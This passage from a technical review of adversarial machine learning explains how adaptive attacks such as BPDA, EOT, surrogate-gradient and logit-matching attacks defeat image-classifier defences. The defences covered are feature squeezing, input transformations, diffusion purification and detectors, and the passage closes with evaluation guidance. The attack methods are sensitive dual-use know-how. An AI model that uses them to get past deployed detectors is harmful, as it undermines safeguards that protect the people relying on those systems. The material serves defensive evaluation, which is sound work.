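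He et al. suggest that combining detectors adds so little because adversarial examples transfer between them. Their measurements only partly support this. Examples made to evade either of the two trained detectors also evaded the third at least 92% of the time, but examples made to evade the third evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The joint attack doesn't need transfer, since it optimises against all the detectors together.

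### Replacing a step on the backward pass

He and colleagues had to search partly by luck because rounding gave them no gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a more general remedy, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the squeezer and $f$ the model. A squeezed image looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can apply the straight-through estimator to $g$:

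$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker squeezes the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the model's gradient at the squeezed image, and uses that gradient to change the unsqueezed $\hat{x}$.

If the gradient points towards a brighter value for the earlier pixel of 85, steps of 2 move it to 87, 89 and 91, all of which still round to 73. As long as no pixel crosses a cut-off, the squeezed image and the gradient stay the same, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction. The fourth step takes it to 93, which rounds to 109 and changes the model's input. The first colour-depth attack by He and colleagues instead computed the gradient at the unsqueezed image, so it could settle on a change that fooled the model without the squeezer but that rounding then undid.

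In its general form, BPDA replaces any step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly, but only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement on the forward pass too made the attack far weaker or useless against some defences, presumably because the attacker is then optimising against a different model. Because the gradients are slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

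The stand-in can also be a neural network. *Keep It Real* (2025), which attacks defences based on image compression, uses both the identity function and a network trained to imitate the compressor. If only some steps lack a gradient, the attacker can keep the exact gradient for the others, as one attack in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) does. Against feature squeezing, the attacker would use the exact gradient for the median filter and the identity function for rounding.

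### Averaging over random transformations

A defender may also choose the squeezer at random for each image. An attacker who optimises against one random choice may find that the example fails on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this by optimising the average result over all the choices the defender might make. With $T$ for the distribution of possible transformations,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

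At every step the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, computes a gradient through each, and takes the average.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to fool classifiers with physical objects, where camera angle and lighting vary by chance. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with an altered pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. They note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object.

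The attacker must apply the formula carefully when the transformation is a rounding step. Suppose a 1-bit squeezer draws its cut-off from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. A pixel at 0.45 turns white about 21% of the time and a pixel at 0.55 about 79% of the time, so the average output rises smoothly with the pixel's value. But the gradient is zero for any single cut-off, so the average of the gradients is also zero. The attacker therefore needs BPDA within each random draw and EOT across the draws.

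### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

Sharma and Chen got past the detector with static attacks, mainly by raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$ of the Carlini and Wagner attack above the 10 used in *Feature Squeezing*. They used the same classifiers, the published joint detectors and thresholds, and 100 random images per dataset. They also tested EAD, a variant of the $L_2$ attack that adds a penalty of $\beta\|x'-x\|_1$ and so tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels.

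The table shows the share of images for which an untargeted attack fooled both classifier and detector, followed by the average $L_2$ distortion.

| Dataset | $\kappa$ | Carlini and Wagner | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% (1.96) | 24% (2.29) |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% (2.47) | 80% (2.77) |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% (3.02) | 95% (3.26) |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (3.80) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% (0.27) | 46% (0.38) |
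| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% (0.71) | 78% (0.88) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% (1.42) | 94% (1.55) |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (2.67) |

High confidence helps so much because a large lead between the logits can shrink considerably before the detector's score reaches its threshold, which is 0.0029 on MNIST. If the model is almost certain of the wrong class before squeezing, the score stays below that threshold only if the squeezed image still gives that class a probability of at least 99.855%. This requires a logit lead of about 6.5. An example that starts with a lead of 10 is therefore detected if squeezing reduces the lead by more than 3.5, while one that starts at 40 can lose about 33.5.

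EAD had higher success rates than the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST but did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at $\kappa = 50$, although Sharma and Chen write that it does better in all cases. Their claim of "minimal visual distortion" is also generous for some of the attacks. BIM reached 100% success on MNIST only when it could change pixels by up to 0.9 of the full range, and they acknowledge that this distortion is clear. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100% with changes of up to 0.07, more than twice the common limit of 8/255.

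Attackers who know about the detector seem to need less distortion on colour images. The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with an average distortion of 0.601, while the static attacks needed more than twice that to exceed a 90% success rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and squeezers.

### The designers' reply

Later versions of *Feature Squeezing* respond to He and colleagues, who had shared their attack code. The designers ran this code against the detector they now recommended for MNIST, which had a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. At the new threshold, the wrong class needed a logit lead of 6.5 after squeezing, up from about 1.7. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% for untargeted attacks, 44% for attacks aimed at the next class in the list and 24% for attacks aimed at the least likely class. The designers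 attribute the drop to the stricter threshold and a different classifier.

Sharma and Chen's results against the same type of detector suggest that the attack was at fault. The figures in brackets are again average $L_2$ distortions.

| Attack on the MNIST detector | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack, run by the designers | 68% (2.80) | 44% (4.14) | 24% (4.67) |
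| Carlini and Wagner, $\kappa = 40$ | 87% (3.59) | 97% (4.94) | 100% (5.72) |
| EAD, $\kappa = 40$ | 97% (3.80) | 100% (5.11) | 100% (5.53) |

An attacker who knows about the detector can also run the static attacks, so this knowledge can't lower the best success rate they can achieve. The static attacks used more distortion, but the designers set no limit on distortion in this test. The adaptive attack was set up for the more lenient threshold, and nobody seems to have increased its confidence to suit the stricter one.

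The designers also point out that the adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary $L_2$ attack. That's a modest obstacle, since attacking 100 images takes a little over half an hour. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

In their reply, the designers also drew the 1-bit squeezer's cut-off at random, from the normal distribution used in the EOT example above, and the success rates fell to 17%, 16% and 8%. They then let the attacker optimise for cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, which raised the rates to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%. Using three fixed values is a crude version of EOT, and the designers report no attack that combined new random draws with BPDA.

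With a random cut-off, the attacker has to raise a black pixel to about 0.7, instead of just past 0.5, to turn it white almost every time. This takes 40% more distortion per pixel, but once the attacker makes the larger change, the randomness hardly matters.

The reply covers only MNIST. The designers had no version of the non-local means filter that their attack software could differentiate, so they didn't run the adaptive attack on their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors. BPDA would allow that test, since the filter's output resembles its input and the identity function could therefore replace the filter when computing gradients.

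### What the extra distortion is worth

The designers' best argument is that an attacker with no limit on distortion can defeat any classifier by producing images that look wrong to a person. They describe many of the adaptive MNIST examples as unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate dropped to 1% for untargeted attacks and 0% for targeted ones.

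Clipping finished examples is a poor test, though, and a fair one would impose the limit during the search. The attack had minimised $L_2$ distortion and typically changed at least one pixel by 0.8 or more, so cutting every change to 0.3 afterwards disrupted perturbations that an attacker could have chosen differently.

Even so, the defence should do fairly well under this limit, because the 1-bit squeezer undoes a change of 0.3 to most pixels of an MNIST digit. The attacker can alter the squeezed digit only through the few grey pixels, mostly along the edges of the strokes. The extra distortion needed to get past the squeezer therefore hinders the attacker here, and doesn't just reflect a weak search.

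The argument is much weaker for colour photographs. An average distortion of 0.601 on a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly a quarter of the change that 3-bit rounding makes to a clean image. The defence nearly tripled the distortion that the attack needed, from 0.214 to 0.601, but the larger distortion can still be invisible. On MNIST, the average distortion of 4.76 is nearly twice the 2.57 that 1-bit rounding causes, and a person would probably notice it.

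The designers also value catching failed attempts, because an online service could then block the client who sent them. The detector flagged 20% to 25% of the attack images that had failed to fool the model. Blocking helps against an attacker who has to experiment on the live service, but one with a copy of the model and the detector can test images in private and send only those that pass.

Some attackers don't need to keep their changes small. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, imitated five Instagram filters, which alter contrast, brightness and colour across a whole picture. They chose the order and strength of the filters with an evolutionary algorithm, which needed no gradients and favoured combinations that both fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier and got past feature squeezing.

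After a search on 200 images, the best fixed sequence of filters changed the classifier's prediction on about 64% of 9,800 new images, and the detector caught only 3.4% of the successful attacks. The detection threshold appears to have been 1.75 out of 2, much more lenient than the 1.14 in the original study, so the low detection rate may overstate the attack's success at evading detection. But a filtered photograph looks ordinary, and limits on $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distortion don't capture what makes one suspicious.

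Forcing attackers to distort images more therefore helps most when a firm has another way to notice altered images, such as a clerk who looks at each scanned cheque. It helps much less when a camera classifies photographs with nobody watching, because an attacker can make whatever changes are needed to fool the classifier.

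## Other input transformations and how they fared under adaptive attack

Feature squeezing compares a model's predictions on an image before and after simplifying it. Most other input-transformation defences transform every image and classify only the result, to try to remove any adversarial change. The transformations tried include JPEG compression, random resizing and generative models. Most of these defences looked strong until someone attacked the transformation and the model together.

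### JPEG compression and rebuilt images

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs. Three were simple: reducing the colours to 3 bits, compressing the image as a JPEG, and averaging the model's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two rebuilt the image.

Total-variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image $z$ that roughly agrees with them. With $M$ equal to 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the rest, it minimises

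$$\|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. An adversarial change that makes neighbours alternate between lighter and darker raises this total, so the change tends to disappear from the rebuilt image.

Quilting rebuilds the image using similar 5-by-5 patches from a bank of one million taken from clean photographs. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, but they still influence which patches the system picks.

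Guo and colleagues claim that their best defence stopped 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. Their grey-box attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know about the transformation, so this attacker is static. In the black-box tests, they made the adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet50 and tried them on networks trained on transformed images. Some of the 90% may therefore come from poor transfer between separately trained networks.

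With total-variation minimisation, quilting and cropping, the retrained networks had 31% to 50% accuracy, depending on the attack, when the attacker had access to the networks themselves. They scored 65% to 70% on clean images, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet50.

Guo and colleagues expected total-variation minimisation and quilting to withstand informed attackers too, because both are random and hard to differentiate. They thought median filters were weak because they are deterministic and easy to differentiate. But randomness and non-differentiability only masked the gradients. Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five transformations, using BPDA against JPEG compression and colour reduction, EOT against cropping, and both techniques against total-variation minimisation and quilting. All their targeted attacks succeeded, and accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%.

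They did this at the smallest distortion that Guo and colleagues had considered, but give its size as a root-mean-square change per pixel value of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the table. Guo and colleagues divided the $L_2$ size of the change by that of the image, and their smallest setting was 0.01. If pixel values are typically around 0.5, this corresponds to 0.005, so the table's figure, which is little more than one level on the 0-to-255 scale, is probably right.

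JPEG compression has done no better on newer systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on web pages that AI agents read as images. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With random noise instead of compression, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. The test used 60 pages, so the true value of the 8.3% figure could be from about 2% to 17%, but the drop is too large to be chance.

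### Random resizing and larger random sets

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resize each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then place it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence needs no retraining. On clean test images that the classifier Inception-v3 got right without the defence, it still got 97.3% right with it. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

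The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy with the defence as the attacker takes more patterns into account.

| Attack | Ignores the defence | Uses one fixed pattern | Uses 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The defence's accuracy was 34 points lower when the Carlini and Wagner attack targeted 21 patterns instead of one. Xie and colleagues should have taken this as a warning that targeting more patterns could lower it further. They called an attack on all the patterns "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge.

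EOT samples a few new patterns at each step, so the attacker doesn't need all of them. The error of the averaged gradient depends on how many patterns the attacker draws and how much their gradients differ. It hardly depends on how many patterns exist, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The attack with 21 patterns fell short because it used the same 21 at every step, and the examples overfitted to them.

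With fresh draws, Athalye and colleagues reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%. They changed no pixel value by more than 0.031, less than the 0.039 that FGSM used in the table, and counted an example as successful only if it fooled the model in all ten trials. The Diverse Inputs attack uses the same kind of random resizing.

Randomness can even help an attacker who can try more than once. If an adversarial example fools a randomised system 20% of the time, sending it ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one error. A system that always transforms the image the same way would give the same answer every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible. If a defence uses it, evaluators should also test a version without it.

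Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen transformations in random order and at random strengths, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it. The transformations include JPEG compression, swirls, noise, zooming and colour changes. Its designers reported 24 times the accuracy of adversarial training under attack. They attacked it with EOT and BPDA, using small neural networks to approximate the transformations on the backward pass.

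The networks imitated the transformations poorly. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it scored 88.1% on clean images. An attack using the imitation networks reduced accuracy to 52.3%. Treating each transformation as the identity when computing gradients reduced it to 36.5%, and using exact gradients where they existed and the imitations elsewhere reduced it to 25.2%.

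One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on inputs within 11 pixels of it, while a crop can move a pixel much further across a 224-pixel image. The defence also applies several transformations in sequence, so one bad imitation can spoil the whole gradient.

The same researchers then built the strongest version they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automated search for the best settings. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 70.8% under ordinary EOT and 85.5% under AutoAttack, but only 6.3% under an attack with a better loss function and optimiser, partly borrowed from work on transfer. Every transformation had an exact gradient, so approximate gradients can't explain why the first two attacks failed. The researchers attribute this to the variance of the gradients. When gradients differ greatly from one random draw to the next, a small sample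 gives the attacker a poor direction.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary EOT had already reduced accuracy to 33.8%, and the better attack only lowered it to 29.9%. This is some robustness, but less than good adversarial training achieves.

### The 2018 re-test of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues broke Guo's and Xie's defences as part of a study of nine papers from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. They chose papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. The table gives accuracies under attack, but it can't be used to rank the defences because the datasets and distortion limits differ.

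| Defence | What it does | Designers' result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images at unusual distances from their neighbours | – | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops activations at random | – | 0% |
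| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | Changes the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model finds likely | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier model to the training data | 16% | 15% |

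This study is usually summarised as finding that seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and that the attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. "Completely" here covers four defences that fell to 0% accuracy and two that fell to 5% and 9%. The partial break was Defense-GAN, which the attack fooled 45% of the time. The designers of the method that fell to 5% told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defence, and high-confidence examples made with no knowledge of its detector got past it. Both forms of adversarial training kept the robustness their designers had claimed.

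A transfer test also revealed a weak direct attack on thermometer encoding, which rounds pixels to a few levels much as colour-depth reduction does. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training reportedly kept 80% accuracy under the designers' direct attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. BPDA lowered its accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding, probably because the designers had trained the network on examples from their own weak attack.

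### Purifying images with a diffusion model

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both try to replace a suspicious image with a clean one, an approach known as adversarial purification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, brought to it a much better image generator. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds noise to the incoming image:

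$$x_{\mathrm{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; \eta$$

Here $x'$ is the possibly adversarial image, $\eta$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

With the usual noise schedule, their main CIFAR-10 setting gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 41 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, while the attacker could change each value by at most 8. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the adversarial change without destroying the picture.

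Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and adversarial images further apart. This result is about distributions, so it doesn't guarantee the right label for any particular image. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one. But that bound starts at the full size of the adversarial change and grows as the defender adds noise, so it doesn't prove that purification removes the change.

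On 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations limited to 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, a ResNet50 behind DiffPure kept 40.9% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training. DiffPure requires neither retraining the classifier nor assuming a particular kind of attack.

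In the DiffPure paper's own tests, a version that removed the noise without any random choices was slightly more accurate than the standard version on clean images (90.8% against 89.0%), but its accuracy fell to 39.9% under AutoAttack. Randomness therefore seemed to account for much of the robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) later reached the same conclusion by attacking purifiers in a setting where randomness gave them no protection. It found that purifiers mostly evade the attacker's chosen direction and do little to remove the adversarial change.

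### Why the gradients were hard to compute

To attack the whole system, the attacker needs a gradient through every denoising step. If $J_k$ holds the derivatives of step $k$ and $\hat{x}$ is the purified image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x} L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_N^\top\, \nabla_{\hat{x}} L$$

Each step runs a large neural network, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to $N$. The long product can also become too small or too large to be useful. If every step shrank a direction by 10%, less than 0.003% of it would remain after 100 steps, while a 10% increase per step would multiply it nearly 14,000 times. Each run also adds different noise, so the attacker has to average over many runs.

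BPDA avoids the long product by treating the purifier as the identity. This works badly for diffusion models, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why by comparing how different purifiers alter clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so the identity is a fair approximation of both, but a diffusion model redraws parts of even a clean image.

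Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward along the denoising process. It recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice small errors from the numerical solver can send the attack in the wrong direction.

### How later attacks lowered the claims

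*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes a simpler attack, which relies on the fact that a diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The attacker computes gradients by ordinary backpropagation through this shorter process, called the surrogate process, and tests the resulting image on the full defence.

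Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% when the attack used adjoint gradients, which are supposedly exact, but only 46.8% when it used surrogate gradients, which are approximate. The next table compares BPDA with direct gradients, either exact or from the surrogate process, for four purification methods at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with direct gradients |
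|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, also based on diffusion | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, an earlier relative of diffusion purification | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The choice of attack also mattered. With the same surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. AutoAttack is a standard test for adversarially trained networks, but it works poorly against randomised defences, as the study of random transformations also found. Lee and Kim's PGD attack took 200 steps with 20 random draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image, but the resulting 46.8% is still only an upper limit on DiffPure's true accuracy under attack.

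DiffPure's results for $L_2$ attacks held up much better. At a limit of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.5% accuracy under PGD with EOT, close to the 78.6% that Nie and colleagues reported under AutoAttack. Their re-test therefore undermines the claim for $L_\infty$ attacks specifically, and does not show that diffusion purification is useless.

*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers were vulnerable when they added only a little noise, and most accurate under attack when they added a moderate amount. It attributes the vulnerability partly to gradients being easier to compute through a short process. If so, some of the benefit of a longer process may disappear when attackers find better ways to compute gradients through it.

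DiffBreak, a newer attack that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. It makes smooth, large-scale changes and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep the image looking natural. A denoiser is unlikely to remove such changes, because they look like ordinary variation between photographs. According to *TARO* (2026), the attack reduced the accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and did the same to a purifier that removes all the noise in one step. This result isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8%, because DiffBreak has no 8/255 limit, but it matters for a firm whose attackers can alter images as they like.

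Researchers continue to propose stronger purifiers. TARO reports resisting DiffBreak, including examples made on the newer DiffPure. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise, and its designers tested it with surrogate gradients and 20 random draws per step. This is a much better test than BPDA alone, but the surrogate process is still an approximation, and a better gradient could lower the results again. Given what happened to DiffPure and GDMP, the new figures are provisional until independent researchers have attacked these defences.

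Diffusion purification is also slow, which Nie and colleagues say makes DiffPure unsuitable for real-time tasks. A firm that compresses its classifier to fit on a phone is unlikely to have room for a diffusion model as well.

### Spectral filtering and multiple resolutions

Two defences from 2024 show that the problem extends to recent work and to methods other than diffusion models. One of them, Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, filters an image's frequency components and then reconstructs the image. Carlini traced its apparent robustness to a bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradients. Fixing one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%.

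*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. The paper reported results close to those of the best adversarially trained models. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues then found that the defence's randomness and the way it combined predictions both masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive techniques removed most of the robustness.

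### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to images, but it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in 2019. The system runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and outputs the most common class. Suppose the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and no other class has a probability above $p_B$. Then no change to the image with an $L_2$ size below

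$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof works because an image and a slightly altered copy are hard to tell apart once noise is added. A change of $L_2$ size $r$ can lower the top class's probability no further than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.32, the distance at which that probability could fall to one half. Better gradients don't help an attacker, because the guarantee covers every possible change within the radius.

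The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. Even if all of 100 copies get the same label, the defender can only conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that $p_A$ is at least 0.933. For $\sigma = 0.25$, that certifies a radius of 0.38. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used, the largest possible radius is 0.95, which is about two and a half times as large but takes 1,000 times the computation.

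Smoothing also lowers accuracy, since the classifier has to recognise noisy images. On ImageNet, the smoothed network that Cohen and colleagues found best for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of clean images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet50. It was both correct and certified at that radius on 49%. More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy further.

The guarantee is also much weaker for $L_\infty$ attacks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 allows a change of only 0.0013 each, or a third of one level on the 0-to-255 scale. A typical $L_\infty$ test allows 4 or 8 levels. The proof does not cover changes beyond the certified radius, which may or may not fool the system.

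### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. Mądry and colleagues write it as a search for weights that do well on the worst change within the limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, training uses PGD to search for the worst change to the input at each step. The network is still differentiable, so standard attacks have usable gradients and the measured robustness is easier to trust. That robustness isn't proven, though, and a better attack could still lower the measurement.

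Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, has risen steadily since Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018. Nie and colleagues' 2022 comparison lists 65.2% without extra training data and 68.6% for a larger network trained with extra data. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with about 94% on clean images. The 2022 and 2024 figures come from AutoAttack, which is a good test for such networks. DiffPure's 46.8% under its stronger re-test is close to the 2018 figure and well below the later ones.

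The main weakness of adversarial training is that it may not protect against kinds of change not used in training. Nie and colleagues quote results for a ResNet50 trained on $L_\infty$ examples from CIFAR-10. It kept 49.0% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks, 19.2% under $L_2$ attacks with a limit of 1, and 4.8% when the attacker slightly warped the image. In their own tests DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%, but the attacks used adjoint gradients, which Lee and Kim later found too weak. Purification may still have an advantage against unfamiliar attacks, though it is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

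Adversarial training has a practical advantage for a model on a phone because it adds computation only during training. The finished network takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary network of the same size, whereas randomised smoothing and diffusion purification add computation for every image. The most robust networks tend to be large, however, so the firm would still have to compress one and then measure how much robustness remained.

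## Running and judging an adaptive evaluation

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Testing a model with an attack gives only an upper limit on its true accuracy under attack, because a better attack could lower the figure, and computing the exact value is impractical for most networks. A firm that tests its own compressed model or detector therefore needs a procedure that exposes weak attacks. Carlini and colleagues turned the mistakes they had seen in published evaluations into a checklist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry describe step by step how they circumvented thirteen defences. Most of the procedure below comes from these two papers.

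### State the threat model

The evaluator first writes down what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a firm with a detector on its phones, the attacker might want any wrong classification, have the phone's copy with its weights, squeezers and thresholds, and be able to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An experiment can disprove the claim that the detector resists this attacker, whereas "our model resists adversarial examples" is too vague to test.

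The attacker's goal determines which errors count. Someone who writes malware gains only if a scanner classifies a malicious program as harmless, so it hardly matters if the scanner flags harmless programs as malicious. The malware writer also has no reason to keep changes to the program small, as long as it still works.

An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's stated limits. If a firm claims robustness up to an $L_2$ distortion of 1.5, an adversarial example with a distortion of 2 doesn't refute it, though it may show that the claim has little practical value.

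Some robustness claims cannot be true. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. One of the thirteen defences claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 altered pixels, although altering 25 is enough to change how people read a digit. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard $L_0$ attack through the whole defence, it needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

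### Attack the undefended model

The evaluator next removes the defence and attacks the undefended model. An ordinary image classifier should fall to almost 0% accuracy at the usual perturbation limits. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and a good score for the defended model would not show that the defence works.

The evaluator then puts the parts of the defence back one at a time. They attack a quantised network first at full precision, then with rounded weights, and then with rounded activations as well. They test a random defence with one fixed random draw before allowing new ones. If accuracy under attack jumps when they restore a part, that part is either making the model more robust or masking the gradients.

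Testing a defence's parts separately can also show where its robustness comes from. ME-Net, another of the thirteen, drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its accuracy was 35% under an attack like the designers' own and 15% when Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the random choices. They then attacked the classifier alone and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network slightly robust, so the reconstruction step contributed little at test time.

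The evaluator also records accuracy on clean images and, for a detector, the share of clean images it rejects at each threshold, since a detector that rejects every image would stop every attack.

### Write a loss that covers the whole defence

An attack on a defence with several parts has to get past all of them, and its loss should improve only when the attack gets closer to doing so. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defence designers used losses that don't meet this condition, so even a perfect optimiser could produce an image that the defence rejects.

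One defence had a classifier and a separate detector for each class, and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class scored it highly enough. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. If the classifier predicted "dog" but the "cat" detector had the highest score, the attack kept raising the cat score and the defence still rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead steered the classifier to one wrong class at a time, then raised that class's detector score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the defence's accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

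For detectors that compare two predictions, as feature squeezing does, the attacker can imitate a clean image. He or she picks an image $x_t$ from another class and looks for a small change that produces the same logits:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \|Z(x+\delta) - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Tramèr and colleagues used this on a detector that compares an image's logits with and without random noise. The detector had caught PGD examples because the model was unusually confident about them, and Carlini and Wagner examples because they lay so close to the decision boundary that noise changed the prediction. The designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Matching the logits of a clean image reduced it to 17%, and matching them under noise as well reduced it to 0%. Against feature squeezing, the attacker would also match the logits of the squeezed versions.

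### Try different kinds of attack

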